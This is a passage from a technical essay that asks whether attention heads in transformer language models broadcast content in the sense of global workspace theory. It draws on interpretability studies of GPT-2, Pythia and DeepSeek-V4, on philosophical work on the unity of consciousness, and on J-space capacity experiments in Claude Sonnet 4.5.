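So far the directions have been random, and training has no reason to leave them that way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (earlier titled *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*), measured how many dimensions attention layers use in practice. They collected 10 million output vectors for each place in the model that they studied, subtracted the average, and used singular value decomposition to find how widely the vectors spread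 along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the spreads are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Vectors that spread equally in all 768 directions have an effective rank of 768. If they spread in only three directions, by 2, 1 and 1, their effective rank is about 2.8 rather than 3, because one direction has twice the spread of each of the others.

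Attention outputs generally had an effective rank of about 60% of the stream's width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the stream itself. In the middle layer of GPT-2, the effective rank was 515 out of 768 dimensions for attention, 703 for the MLP and 656 for the stream. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 2,523 out of 4,096 for attention. In two Qwen3 results in the paper's appendix, however, one of them on computer code, the stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output.

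Wang, Ge and colleagues also tested how many dimensions of the attention output the rest of the model needs. In the Llama layer, they kept only the output's strongest directions and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the whole output was recovered. Keeping 39.1% of the dimensions recovered over 99% of it, while MLP outputs required 95.3% of their dimensions.

A low effective rank can have causes other than overlap between the heads' write subspaces. The researchers suggest overlap as an intuitive explanation, and twelve heads would have to overlap if each used all 64 of its dimensions inside a space of only 515. But each head might use only about 43 of its dimensions and share none of them. The heads might also write in perpendicular directions at different strengths. For example, two perpendicular directions with spreads of 10 and 1 have an effective rank of only 1.36,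 although a later component can separate them without error.

Heads may also gather related contents, so that their results rise and fall together. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Ge and colleagues found that the effective rank falls further when the results pass through $W_O$. The output matrix itself therefore scales some directions more than others. This could be because the blocks of different heads overlap or because each block has some weak rows of its own, and the effective rank doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

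The measurements are also consistent with the invertibility result, since a matrix can shrink some directions to almost nothing and still be invertible, but they show that exact recovery would be fragile. In the Llama layer, about a quarter of the attention output's directions had less than 1% of the spread of the strongest one. To bring these up to the same strength, a later component would have to multiply them by more than 100, which would magnify any earlier content along those directions just as much. The researchers chose the 1% mark because it is about the precision of a number format that many models run in, so rounding could erase some of the information that exact arithmetic would preserve.

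When a layer's attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions, there is less room for the outputs of different heads to remain separate, but more room for other content in the residual stream. Adding these outputs to the stream barely changes content along directions that the layer's attention hardly uses.

Separation also depends on where later components read. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses the composition score to compare every earlier head's write directions with every later head's read directions. For random orientations, the squared score averages exactly $1/768$ in GPT-2 small. In the trained model, most pairs scored significantly above or below this chance level. For value composition, where the later head copies the content, 65% of pairs were significantly below and 25% significantly above. The figures were 34% below and 55% above for key composition, and 27% below and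 61% above for query composition.

The low scores for value composition are what we would expect if training protected copied content from interference, since copying has no threshold to remove the interference. The paper leaves the cause open. In the Pythia models, avoidance seems to be learned, because random initial weights score at chance and pairs below chance appear only after the first thousand training steps, later than pairs above chance. However, the test establishes only that a score differs reliably from chance. Chance scores vary very little over thousands of pairs of directions, so even a modest departure counts as significant. The scores are also computed from the weights alone, so they don't measure how strong the interference is on real text.

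For a typical pair of heads, then, a later head that copies from a position picks up less of the earlier head's output than it would with random directions. This is good evidence that what the heads write can stay partly separate in the sum, but not that a later component can recover any head's entire output, which the dimension count makes very unlikely.

### Models with several residual streams

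All of this assumes one vector per position, but some newer models keep several. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, at ByteDance, replaced the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X_l$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. In one notation for this design and its successors, layer $l$ updates the streams by

$$X_{l+1} = R_l X_l + p_l^\top F_l(a_l X_l)$$

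The read weights $a_l$ combine the $n$ streams into one vector, which goes into the layer $F_l$ (attention or an MLP). The write weights $p_l$ add a different multiple of the layer's single output vector to each stream, and the matrix $R_l$ mixes the existing streams. $a_l$, $p_l$ and $R_l$ can all depend on the input. The streams start as copies of the same token vector, and at the end the model adds them together to make its prediction.

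The free choice of $R_l$ caused trouble in large models, because many layers multiply their mixing matrices together. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, saw this product amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their version, from DeepSeek, keeps the update equation but requires

$$R_l \ge 0, \qquad R_l \mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^\top R_l = \mathbf{1}^\top$$

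Every entry in the mixing matrix is zero or positive, and every row and column sums to 1. Before the layer's output is added, each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, so repeated mixing cannot make the streams grow without bound. Both DeepSeek-V4 models, whose weights are public, use this design with four streams.

The layer still adds its heads together before writing to the streams. *oHC* (2026) describes an attention layer as returning a single row of numbers, which the model then distributes over the streams, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes reading and writing the same way. Suppose two heads write $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and the write weights for two streams are 1 and 0.5. The streams receive $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 1.5)$. Both contain the heads' contributions in the same proportion, so the second copy doesn't help separate the heads.

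Several streams can, however, help separate a layer's output from what came before it. Suppose the heads' total is again $(5, 8)$ and both streams already held $(1, 0)$. After the layer writes to them with weights of 1 and 0.5, they hold $(6, 8)$ and $(3.5, 4)$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the earlier content and leaves $(2.5, 4)$, half of the layer's output. Doubling this and applying the two rules from before gives 2 and 3 again.

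Zhu and colleagues' original design would allow a later layer to do this subtraction, because its read weights can be negative. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the read and write weights positive to stop signals from cancelling, so every layer receives a sum of the streams and never a difference between them. Only the small calculation that sets the weights can compare the streams directly.

Whether the streams hold different things depends partly on the mixing between them. In Xie and colleagues' preliminary tests of the unconstrained design, the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 improvement in training loss. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites later work in which a model kept most of its quality after the mixing was removed. Without mixing, each stream would keep its own running total, and two contents could differ in which stream stores them as well as in direction.

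The argument for one summed broadcast relied on two facts about ordinary transformers: a layer adds its heads' outputs together, and every later component starts from the same vector. The first is also true of DeepSeek-V4, but the second is not, since its layers can weight the four streams differently. If the number of vectors determined the number of broadcasts, each of its attention layers would make four broadcasts of the same total, scaled differently, which is surely the wrong count. And if four vectors can carry one content, it's hard to see why putting several contents into one vector should be enough to make them one. The summation argument also needs the premise that later components cannot separate the contents, which is false for narrow contents when few are active.

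A different design goes some way towards undoing the sum across layers. In Attention Residuals, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes them, the model stores each layer's output separately. Every later layer then takes a weighted average of the stored outputs, with weights from a softmax over the layers:

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's starting vector and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. If one weight were close to 1, a later layer would receive a single attention layer's output almost alone, and could in principle separate that layer's heads by the method that works for $y$. The formula allows this, but trained models may never do it. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so a version that uses less groups the layers into blocks and keeps only the sum of the outputs in each block.

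## Does a head's output reach many readers or a few?

Later components can separate narrow contents that share a vector, but a separable content may still have only one reader, and a broadcast needs many different readers. The inhibition signal in GPT-2 small doesn't meet this requirement, because all the heads known to read it do the same job. One circuit can't show whether that is typical, so we need evidence about how many components read what a head writes.

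### Available, aligned and used

"Reading" can mean three things. A head's output is *available* to a later component if it is in the vector that the component takes as input. It is *aligned* with the component if the component's weights pick up, more strongly than expected by chance, the directions the head writes to. The component *uses* the output if removing the output would change the component's behavior.

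Suppose a head writes a signal at some position, and three later heads form their queries there. The signal is available to all three, but the first two read only directions at right angles to it, so only the third is aligned with it. Say the signal adds 1 to the third head's score for an earlier position. If that position and its only rival both scored 2 before the signal was added, the third head's attention to the position rises from 50% to 73%, and the head has used the signal. With the same weights and signal but a rival that scored 10, attention rises only from 0.03% to 0.09%, and the signal barely changes what the head does.

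Being available to later heads is not enough to make a head's output a broadcast. Franco and Crovella (2024) report in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least something into the directions that any given later head uses for its queries or keys. If that were enough, nearly every head would be broadcasting nearly all the time.

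### Alignment across whole models

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures alignment for every possible writer-reader pair in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. It extends the composition score to single MLP neurons, the token and position embedding matrices, and the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion.

The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines:

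$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared strength in its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared sensitivity in its $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. If 80% of a writer's squared strength is in a direction that accounts for 50% of the reader's squared sensitivity, and no other directions overlap, $C^2$ is 0.4.

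The chance level of 1/768 in GPT-2 small follows from this formula. Rotating the writer's directions at random in $d$ dimensions makes each squared cosine average $1/d$. The $p_k$ and the $q_\ell$ each sum to 1, so $C^2$ also averages $1/d$, whatever the strengths are. The spread around this average also has an exact formula, so the paper can give each pair's score as a number of standard deviations above or below chance.

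In each of the seven models, 70 to 89% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over queries, keys and values. Some of these pairs are above chance. Others are below it, which suggests that the reading head takes in less of the writing head's output than it would by chance.

Even a modest difference from chance passes the two-standard-deviation line, as one pair in GPT-2 small shows. With head 4.7 as the writer and 8.10 as the reader, a score of zero would be 36 standard deviations below chance. One standard deviation is therefore 1/36 of the chance level, and two are less than 6% of it. This pair scored 15.7 standard deviations above chance, so its squared score is only about 44% higher than a random pair's.

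Avoidance may reduce interference, but it doesn't stop a head from reading another head's output. Among the below-chance pairs for value composition in GPT-2 small, the median is 10 standard deviations below chance. If the spread is similar for those pairs, the same conversion puts the squared score at about 72% of its chance level.

### Five readers or thirty-one

The paper uses a stricter standard to draw a graph of links between heads. It compares each pair of heads with other pairs of the same kind, separated by the same number of layers, and keeps the pair if it is far enough above that group's median, after correcting for the number of pairs tested. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately, and 1,051 of them pass.

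Those links connect 717 of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. On average, a head therefore has about five linked readers among the 66 heads in later layers. Under the looser standard, 47% of pairs score above chance for a typical kind of composition, which would give a head about 31 aligned readers. Whether a head has few or many readers therefore depends largely on the threshold.

The stricter standard is also bad at detecting a broadcast in which nearly all heads write and read in one common format. It counts a pair as linked only if the pair is exceptional relative to the median, and a common format would raise the median, so its links would no longer stand out. An average of five linked readers is therefore weak evidence against a shared format.

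The paper's introduction raises the question of whether heads share common channels in a "broadcast" style or tend to use private ones. Its closest answer is that in GPT-2 small, the first two layers mostly contain what the paper calls broadcasting heads, whose output many later heads are aligned to read, while the middle and later layers mostly contain receivers. The paper doesn't give a single answer for the whole model or list the number of readers for each head.

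Even early heads reach some readers more than others. Under the looser standard, layer 0 heads tend to score below chance with heads in layers 1 to 7, but well above chance with heads in layers 10 and 11 and with the final prediction step.

Some links between neurons look more like private connections than broadcasts. Among the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, 2,066 have a cosine of at least 0.5 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads. Random directions would produce essentially no such pairs. On ordinary text, the activity of these paired neurons has a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The alignment is therefore reflected in the neurons' activity, but the correlation doesn't prove that one neuron drives the other.

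### Hubs, and what another measure finds

A few heads could also have many more readers than the average of five. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for heads that are the best-aligned writer for many later heads, using a measure that compares whole subspaces and ignores strength. For keys, two heads in layer 4 of GPT-2 small stood out. Head 4.11 is the previous-token head that helps induction heads find their target. Earlier work on the name-completion circuit had not singled out the second, head 4.7.

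Head 4.7 mostly attends from each position to itself. Its value matrix lines up with directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output matrix lines up with directions that many later heads use for queries, keys or values. We would expect this pattern from a relay with many inputs and many possible readers. But the residual stream already carries content forward at the same position, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open what 4.7 adds. They found similar heads in BLOOM-560M, another small language model.

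The choice of measure matters a good deal. The same researchers ranked pairs of heads by alignment and tested how well the highest-ranked pairs picked out 36 heads with recognised roles among GPT-2 small's 144. A random ranking would score about 0.25. The researchers' own measure averaged 0.395, but the composition score, which underlies the communication map, averaged 0.265. That is barely better than chance, although most of the recognised roles come from a single task. The map does, however, rank head 4.11 as the top writer into the keys of all five induction heads tested, a link that researchers had already established by other means.

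### Do communities limit the audience?

If heads formed closed groups, each head's output would reach only a limited set of readers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* applies a standard clustering algorithm to the graph of GPT-2 small and finds five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spread over at least eight of the twelve layers.

These communities are far from closed, since roughly half of the links' weight connects heads in different communities. This estimate comes from modularity, the usual measure of clustering, which is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected if the same heads formed links at random. Modularity here is 0.283, and chance would put about 21% of the weight inside five communities of these sizes, so the actual share inside is about 50%.

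One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The paper tested this community by giving GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The intact model predicts the repeat better than the first copy, with a loss 12.4 nats lower per token. (Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, measured in nats.) The paper then replaced what each of the 30 heads gathers with its average value, so that the heads kept writing but no longer responded to the text. This removed 94.7% of the advantage, while doing the same to random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%.

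The five induction heads can't explain the result by themselves. Freezing only those five removed 60.8% of the advantage, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. Copying depends on this group of heads, which was identified from the weights alone.

However, this doesn't show that the heads send output only to one another, because the experiment disabled the sending heads without identifying which components read their output. Disabling them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token about 40% less probability, so the group probably does more than copy repeated sequences.

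The result was less clear in other models. In GPT-2 medium, freezing a community of 47 heads removed 93.4% of the advantage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community was not small, with 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets of heads did so much damage that the comparison is uninformative.

### A plane that many components share

The same paper also has an experiment that points towards a shared line. It pools the directions of all the heads, together with the matrices for tokens, positions and predictions:

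$$S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\mathrm{trace}(X X^\top)}$$

Each $X$ is one such matrix, arranged so that its rows match the stream's dimensions. Each head contributes four matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output. For a unit vector $v$, the number $v S v^\top$ adds up how strongly these matrices read or write along $v$, weighting them equally. The directions with the highest totals are the leading eigenvectors of $S$.

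From the top ten, the paper chose the two most strongly tied to position in the text relative to token identity, because copying a sequence requires keeping track of positions. It then removed the plane spanned by these two from the vector before every layer and before the final prediction. In six models, this destroyed 82 to 96% of the advantage on repeated text, while removing random planes destroyed at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, the plane takes up two of 4,096 dimensions.

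Much more than copying evidently depends on these two directions. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. A rise of 8.1 nats means the right token's probability fell by a factor of more than 3,000. This fits a channel that many processes share better than one reserved for copying.

The effect of removing the plane could also be general damage. In Pythia-6.9B, the plane lies partly along the directions in which the model's activity varies most, with a cosine of 0.83 for the closest pair. Removing such a large part of the vector would change how much the normalisation step scales up everything else, so later components could fail even if they never used the plane's contents.

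The experiment also doesn't show how many readers the plane has. It removes the plane from every component's input at once, so copying would fail whether hundreds of heads needed the information or only the previous-token heads did. The pooled total counts writing as well as reading, so a high value might reflect many senders rather than many readers. The totals also fall smoothly from one eigenvector to the next, so no gap separates a few public directions from the rest.

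GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream before the first layer. If this line carries position, the information did not originate in a head, so the line may be shared without being a head's broadcast.

### From possible traffic to actual use

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* states that weights show which connections are possible, not which ones are used on a given input. In one experiment, the paper ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how well their output aligned with the five induction heads, then froze the highest-ranked ones. Freezing the top 100 destroyed only 0.6% of the copying advantage. Freezing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%, against 0.1% for matched random neurons. Alignment therefore has some predictive value across a large group of neurons, but it is little help in predicting whether any one connection matters.

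Researchers have to run the model to measure how later heads use a head's output. Franco and Crovella split each attention score in the name-completion task into contributions from 64 pairs of query and key directions. They discarded as noise the largest set of contributions whose sum was zero or less. If the contributions were 6, 3, 1, 0.5 and −1.5, the last three would cancel out and only 6 and 3 would remain. In GPT-2 small, typically 20 or fewer pairs remained, and often just two or three. These pairs could generally be traced back to a small set of earlier heads that was enough to explain the score.

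That counts writers per reader, while a broadcast requires many readers per writer. But each connection links one writer to one reader, so if most readers depend on only a few writers, most writers can't have many readers. A few writers could still reach nearly every reader.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method and came closer to counting connections directly. For a head that attends to a given position, they split each earlier component's output into pieces, one for each direction the head reads. They removed these pieces in order of estimated importance until the head's attention to that position fell below a threshold. They recorded the removed pieces as connections, then repeated the process for the heads that had supplied them.

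| Task | Model | Components | Connections | Connections per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 1.8 |
| Completing a name | Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 2.5 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | GPT-2 small | 27 | 28 | 1.0 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 8 | 7 | 0.9 |

The last column, derived from the other two, looks much more like messages to a few readers than broadcasts, but it is an undercount. The method records only signals that steer attention, so it leaves out content that heads copy through their values and anything that MLPs read. It stops removing pieces once attention has fallen, so it can miss redundant connections. It also follows only the paths that lead to one answer.

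The missing MLPs could be important. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined 20 influential heads in GPT-J (2021) while it added two numbers. Eleven of them gathered the two numbers from earlier in the text, and later MLPs were the main readers of their output. Four more passed a mixture of the numbers and their sum to later MLPs, and five sent the sum to the final prediction step. A count limited to attention would miss most of these readers.

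Including MLPs raises the question of what to count as one reader. In GPT-2 small, a single MLP contains 3,072 neurons, each with its own read direction. If ten MLPs read the same content, it could have ten readers or tens of thousands, depending on whether we count MLPs or neurons. Counting the different jobs readers do is a better guide than counting readers, since neurons that all respond to "Mary" in the same way add little variety.

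A head's readers may also change with the text. Franco and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 receives very different signals depending on which name comes first. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature that seems to represent the second item in a parallel pair, and 9.9 uses this mark to find it. When the right name comes first, 9.9 can't use that mark and relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These interpretations come from a language model's descriptions of the features and are only suggestive, but the measured signals differ clearly. A head could therefore have two readers on any one prompt and dozens across all the text it processes.

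All these models are small or old by the standards of 2026. The communication map covers only models below 10 billion parameters, and none of its seven models uses grouped-query attention. With grouped-query attention, a signal that enters through values automatically has several aligned readers, so we can't apply a figure like five readers per head to newer models that use it.

### How large an audience does a workspace need?

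A better test would hide one piece of content from one later component at a time, leaving the rest of the model's input unchanged. The content would count as a broadcast if this altered many components with different functions, such as a head choosing where to attend and an MLP retrieving a related fact, and as a private line if it altered only one component or several with the same function. Researchers can already run such tests with path patching, but they would need to cover many kinds of text, since one task may involve only a few of the components that can read the content.

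Most of the evidence so far falls between these two results. Many components are weakly aligned with what a head writes, some are strongly aligned, and only a few seem to use it on any one prompt. Workspace theory doesn't rule this out, because Baars's message goes to the specialists that can understand it, and neither he nor Dehaene and Naccache say how many must receive it. A driver may brake at a red light while a passenger only remarks on its colour, but both are conscious of it.

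The theory does require that many kinds of component be able to read a content, so that different ones can use it on different occasions. The passenger, for example, could have used the same information to shout a warning. Having few readers at any one moment is then compatible with a broadcast. But if the content can reach only a fixed handful of components, no other process can use it when the task changes, and the model is routing it.

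On present evidence, the inhibition signal looks like routing. Merullo and colleagues found the same mechanism in tasks with names and with lists of objects, but in both tasks the signal determined what a mover head skipped. Reusing a signal in a new task doesn't make its readers more varied if the same kind of component uses it the same way each time.

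## What makes two broadcasts two?

A signal that only one kind of component can use is routing, not broadcast. If several of the contents that heads write at one position do have varied readers, we need a rule for when two contents belong to the same broadcast. Two such rules were implicit in the earlier arguments, counting vectors in the case for one summed broadcast and counting messages in the case for several. Research on consciousness suggests two more, counting audiences and counting workspaces.

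We can try them on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 write a signal about which word to skip, and head 8.3 seems to write one about which words would fit. Suppose that all three write at the same position on one prompt, and that both signals have enough readers to be broadcasts.

| Criterion | Two contents belong together if | Result for the three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | the same vector carries them | One broadcast |
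| Content | neither can change without the other | Two broadcasts, "skip" and "fits" |
| Audience | the same components can read them jointly | One if every later component counts as a reader, but two overlapping audiences if only aligned components do |
| Exclusion | they compete for the same limited room | No count, since nobody has shown that the two signals compete |

### Counting vectors

Counting broadcasts by medium is easy because it requires no facts about what the heads do. For the same reason, it would wrongly count one broadcast in a layer whose twelve heads all wrote nothing.

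The rule also gives no natural point at which one broadcast ends. The vector that carries layer 8's output also carries the output of every earlier layer, and later layers will add theirs. If sharing a vector is enough to make two signals one broadcast, the name "Mary" written by heads in layer 9 belongs to the same broadcast as the skip signal that helped those heads find it. We could avoid this by treating each layer's addition as a new broadcast, but then the number of broadcasts would just be the number of layers.

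### Counting messages

The content criterion needs a definition of an independent message. Let $a$ be the direction of the skip signal and $b$ the direction of the signal for words that fit. Together the heads add

$$s\,a + f\,b$$

where $s$ and $f$ are the strengths of the two signals. If $f$ is always exactly twice $s$, the heads only ever write multiples of $a + 2b$, and a component that reads one signal learns nothing more by reading the other. That is one message. If $s$ and $f$ can vary separately, there are two. It makes no difference how many heads supply each signal, so the two inhibition heads count once.

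This rule fits the evidence on heads much better than counting vectors does, but it leaves open how finely to divide a content. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, distinguish being conscious of red and of a square from being conscious of a red square. A red square beside a blue circle has the same four features as a red circle beside a blue square, so a list of features doesn't distinguish the scenes. Under the rule, either scene could count as four contents, one for each feature, or two, one for each object.

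The J-lens cannot settle this. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it shows which concepts are active but not how the model combines them. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" might reflect three messages or the single thought that spiders have eight legs.

### Counting audiences

Bayne and Chalmers call a content access-conscious if the subject can report it, reason with it and use it to control behaviour deliberately. Two such contents, $P$ and $Q$, are *access-unified* if the conjunction "$P$ and $Q$" is available for the same uses. For example, someone who sees a book and feels a pain can normally report both at once, and can look in the book for a remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* describes access-unified contents as accessible to the same consumers, which is closer to the question about broadcasts.

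In a transformer, we can treat components as the consumers. Suppose contents $a$ and $b$ each have strength 1 when present, and an MLP neuron adds the two strengths and responds only if the total is above 1.5. It responds when both contents are present but not to either alone, so the conjunction affects what the model does next. If one neuron reads only $a$ and another only $b$, nothing responds to the conjunction until a later component reads both neurons' outputs.

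However, two contents can have the same consumers without being jointly available. Bayne and Chalmers illustrate this with George Sperling's 1960 experiment. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. After the letters vanished, a tone indicated which row to report, and people got 3.3 of its four letters right on average. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, roughly ten of the twelve letters must have been available just after the flash. But when Sperling asked for the whole grid, people reported only 4.5 letters.

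On the natural interpretation, the same speech system could use any one row but not all three, because the route to it is too narrow. Bayne and Chalmers allow that people may have had all the letters and lost some while reporting them. Even if so, a system could have such a narrow route, so contents that are individually accessible need not be jointly accessible. The three-dimensional inhibition channel in GPT-2 small, which becomes crowded with nine or ten list items, may be a small example of this.

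Joint accessibility, as Bayne and Chalmers define it, also requires only that a subject could use both contents, not that anything is using both at the moment. This supports defining a content's audience as the components that can read it, rather than the few that use it on one prompt. But if availability is enough, every content at a position has the same audience and we are back to counting vectors, so alignment is the more useful standard.

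By that standard, different but overlapping sets of heads read the two signals in layer 8. At least three name movers read the skip signal, while the evidence for the other signal concerns only one of them, head 9.9.

### When audiences overlap

A related puzzle in philosophy is whether consciousness could be *partially unified*, with state $A$ unified with $B$, and $B$ with $C$, but $A$ not unified with $C$. Bayne and Chalmers quote Susan Hurley, who argued in 1998 that our inability to imagine what partial unity is like does not make it unintelligible, since there need not be anything it is like. They suspect that partial unity is impossible and perhaps incoherent. But their doubt is about experience, specifically whether one subject could have experiences $A$, $B$ and $C$ without a single experience that includes all three.

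Partial unity of access is much less mysterious, and a narrow route is enough to produce it. Suppose the route can carry ten units of information, and that $A$ and $C$ take six units each while $B$ takes three. $A$ and $B$ fit through together, and so do $B$ and $C$, because each pair takes nine units. $A$ and $C$ can't fit through together because they would need twelve.

The number of broadcasts can also be unclear when components differ in what they read. For example, component 1 might read $A$ and $B$, while component 2 reads $B$ and $C$.

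- There are three if contents must have exactly the same readers, because $A$ reaches only component 1, $C$ reaches only component 2, and $B$ reaches both.
- There are two if a broadcast is a group of contents that some component receives together, with $B$ belonging to both groups.
- There is one if we put contents together whenever a chain of shared readers connects them.

No fact about the model settles which of these answers is right. To count broadcasts, we have to sort contents into groups that don't overlap, and grouping them by shared readers doesn't guarantee this. That wouldn't matter if heads had closed groups of readers, but the communities of heads in GPT-2 small are far from closed, so overlap is probably the normal case. Counting audiences can then show which contents are able to interact, but it doesn't give a whole number of broadcasts.

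### Why a workspace holds one content at a time

This problem doesn't arise in global workspace theory, because every broadcast goes to all the processors. Since the receiving processors are always the same, they can't be used to tell contents apart, so the workspace keeps contents separate by admitting them one at a time.

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux trace this limit to the dense connections among workspace neurons, and their Stroop simulation suggests why such a workspace would need it. If a second pattern amplified the word units while the first was suppressing them, those units would receive opposing signals.

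In their 2026 commentary on the J-space, Dehaene and Naccache add that a content should get in either fully or not at all, depending on whether other contents have already taken the available capacity. This would explain why attending to one thing can delay a person's awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds, an effect called the psychological refractory period.

Under the exclusion criterion, two contents belong to the same workspace if the presence of one tends to keep the other out, because they are then competing for the same space. If each workspace holds one content at a time, the number of workspaces equals the number of simultaneous broadcasts.

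Interference between two contents is evidence that they share capacity, but a lack of interference is weak evidence that they have separate capacity unless the capacity is nearly full. Similarly, two callers who can never get through at the same time are probably sharing a telephone line, but if they can both get through, they might have separate lines or one line with room for two calls.

### How much the J-space holds

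Gurnee and colleagues looked for limits of this kind in the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth, they found workspace-like content from about layer 38 to 92.

They first counted active directions. At each position and layer, they rebuilt the residual stream vector as closely as they could from $K$ J-lens vectors, raising $K$ until another J-lens vector improved the match less than a random direction did in a control. The count was typically near zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied with the text.

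Several of these 25 vectors can reflect a single idea. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To estimate how many ideas fit, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and looked at the lens after each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 lens tokens in any workspace layer.

When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and this number did not grow as the list went on. At layer 79 alone, it showed only one or two. When the words came from one category, the lens showed nearly the whole list after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, and the lens was showing its members.

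Gurnee and colleagues explain the gap between six and one or two by saying that the J-space can store different concepts in different layers. The number of items it holds "at a time" therefore depends on what counts as a moment. If each layer is a moment, the J-space holds one or two unrelated items, which is close to the single content of workspace theory, but it holds about six if the whole pass through the model is one moment.

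New categories also displaced old ones. When the researchers followed eight animals with eight colours, colour words dominated the lens after the first colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed for its whole block and disappeared within a few words of the next category's arrival. Individual words lasted a long time within a block, so the amount of intervening text did not explain their disappearance.

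The measure itself builds in some of the competition for room that displacement seems to show, because only 25 tokens can rank in the top 25. If the animal words all have a score of 8 and 25 colour words rise from 0 to 9, the animal words drop out of the top 25 even though their scores haven't changed. The main findings held up at other cutoffs, but any cutoff by rank has this property. The low count for unrelated words is harder to dismiss as an effect of the cutoff, since the top 25 has room for far more than one or two of them.

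### Holding two things in mind

A more direct test of exclusion is to ask the model for two contents at once. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. In another version, it concentrated on citrus fruits and the value of $3^2 - 2$.

At positions where one of the two contents was among the top ten lens tokens, the researchers measured how often the other was too. As a control, they checked for the second content in a separate prompt that gave the model only the second task.

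| Contents held together | How often the second was also present | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts shared positions about as often as chance would predict, but the arithmetic answer and the concept mostly appeared at different positions. In one example, citrus words appeared at "ook" (from "crookedly") and the answer, seven, appeared at the following "on". Dividing the positions this way had a modest negative effect, mainly on the arithmetic. The answer reached the top five lens tokens somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model did only the sum, and in 72% when it also had to hold a concept.

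By the exclusion criterion, the concept and the answer compete for the same space at one position. But the model can put them in different positions, which a person with a single workspace cannot do. Competition seems to be limited to each position's vector, so a long text could have thousands of workspace-like contents side by side, even if each vector holds only one.

The two concepts, fruits and animals, are a harder case. They hardly interfere, so the criterion doesn't place them in one workspace, but the same set of directions carries both, so it would be strange to say that each has its own. The J-space may have room for two undemanding concepts, as the one or two list words at a single layer suggest.

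### Settling on one reading

Workspace theory predicts a sharp choice when the evidence is balanced. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. They mixed the input vectors of the two names,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 (purely country $B$) to 1 (purely country $A$). At every layer they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its pure-$B$ value to its pure-$A$ value.

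In early layers, a slightly larger $\alpha$ moved the activation slightly closer to $A$. From about layer 38, the activation stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. For each pair, the researchers also picked the mixture that was most ambiguous on average. Around halfway through the model, most trials with this mixture had settled near one country or the other in the J-space, while many were still near the midpoint in the rest of the activation, which settled a little later.

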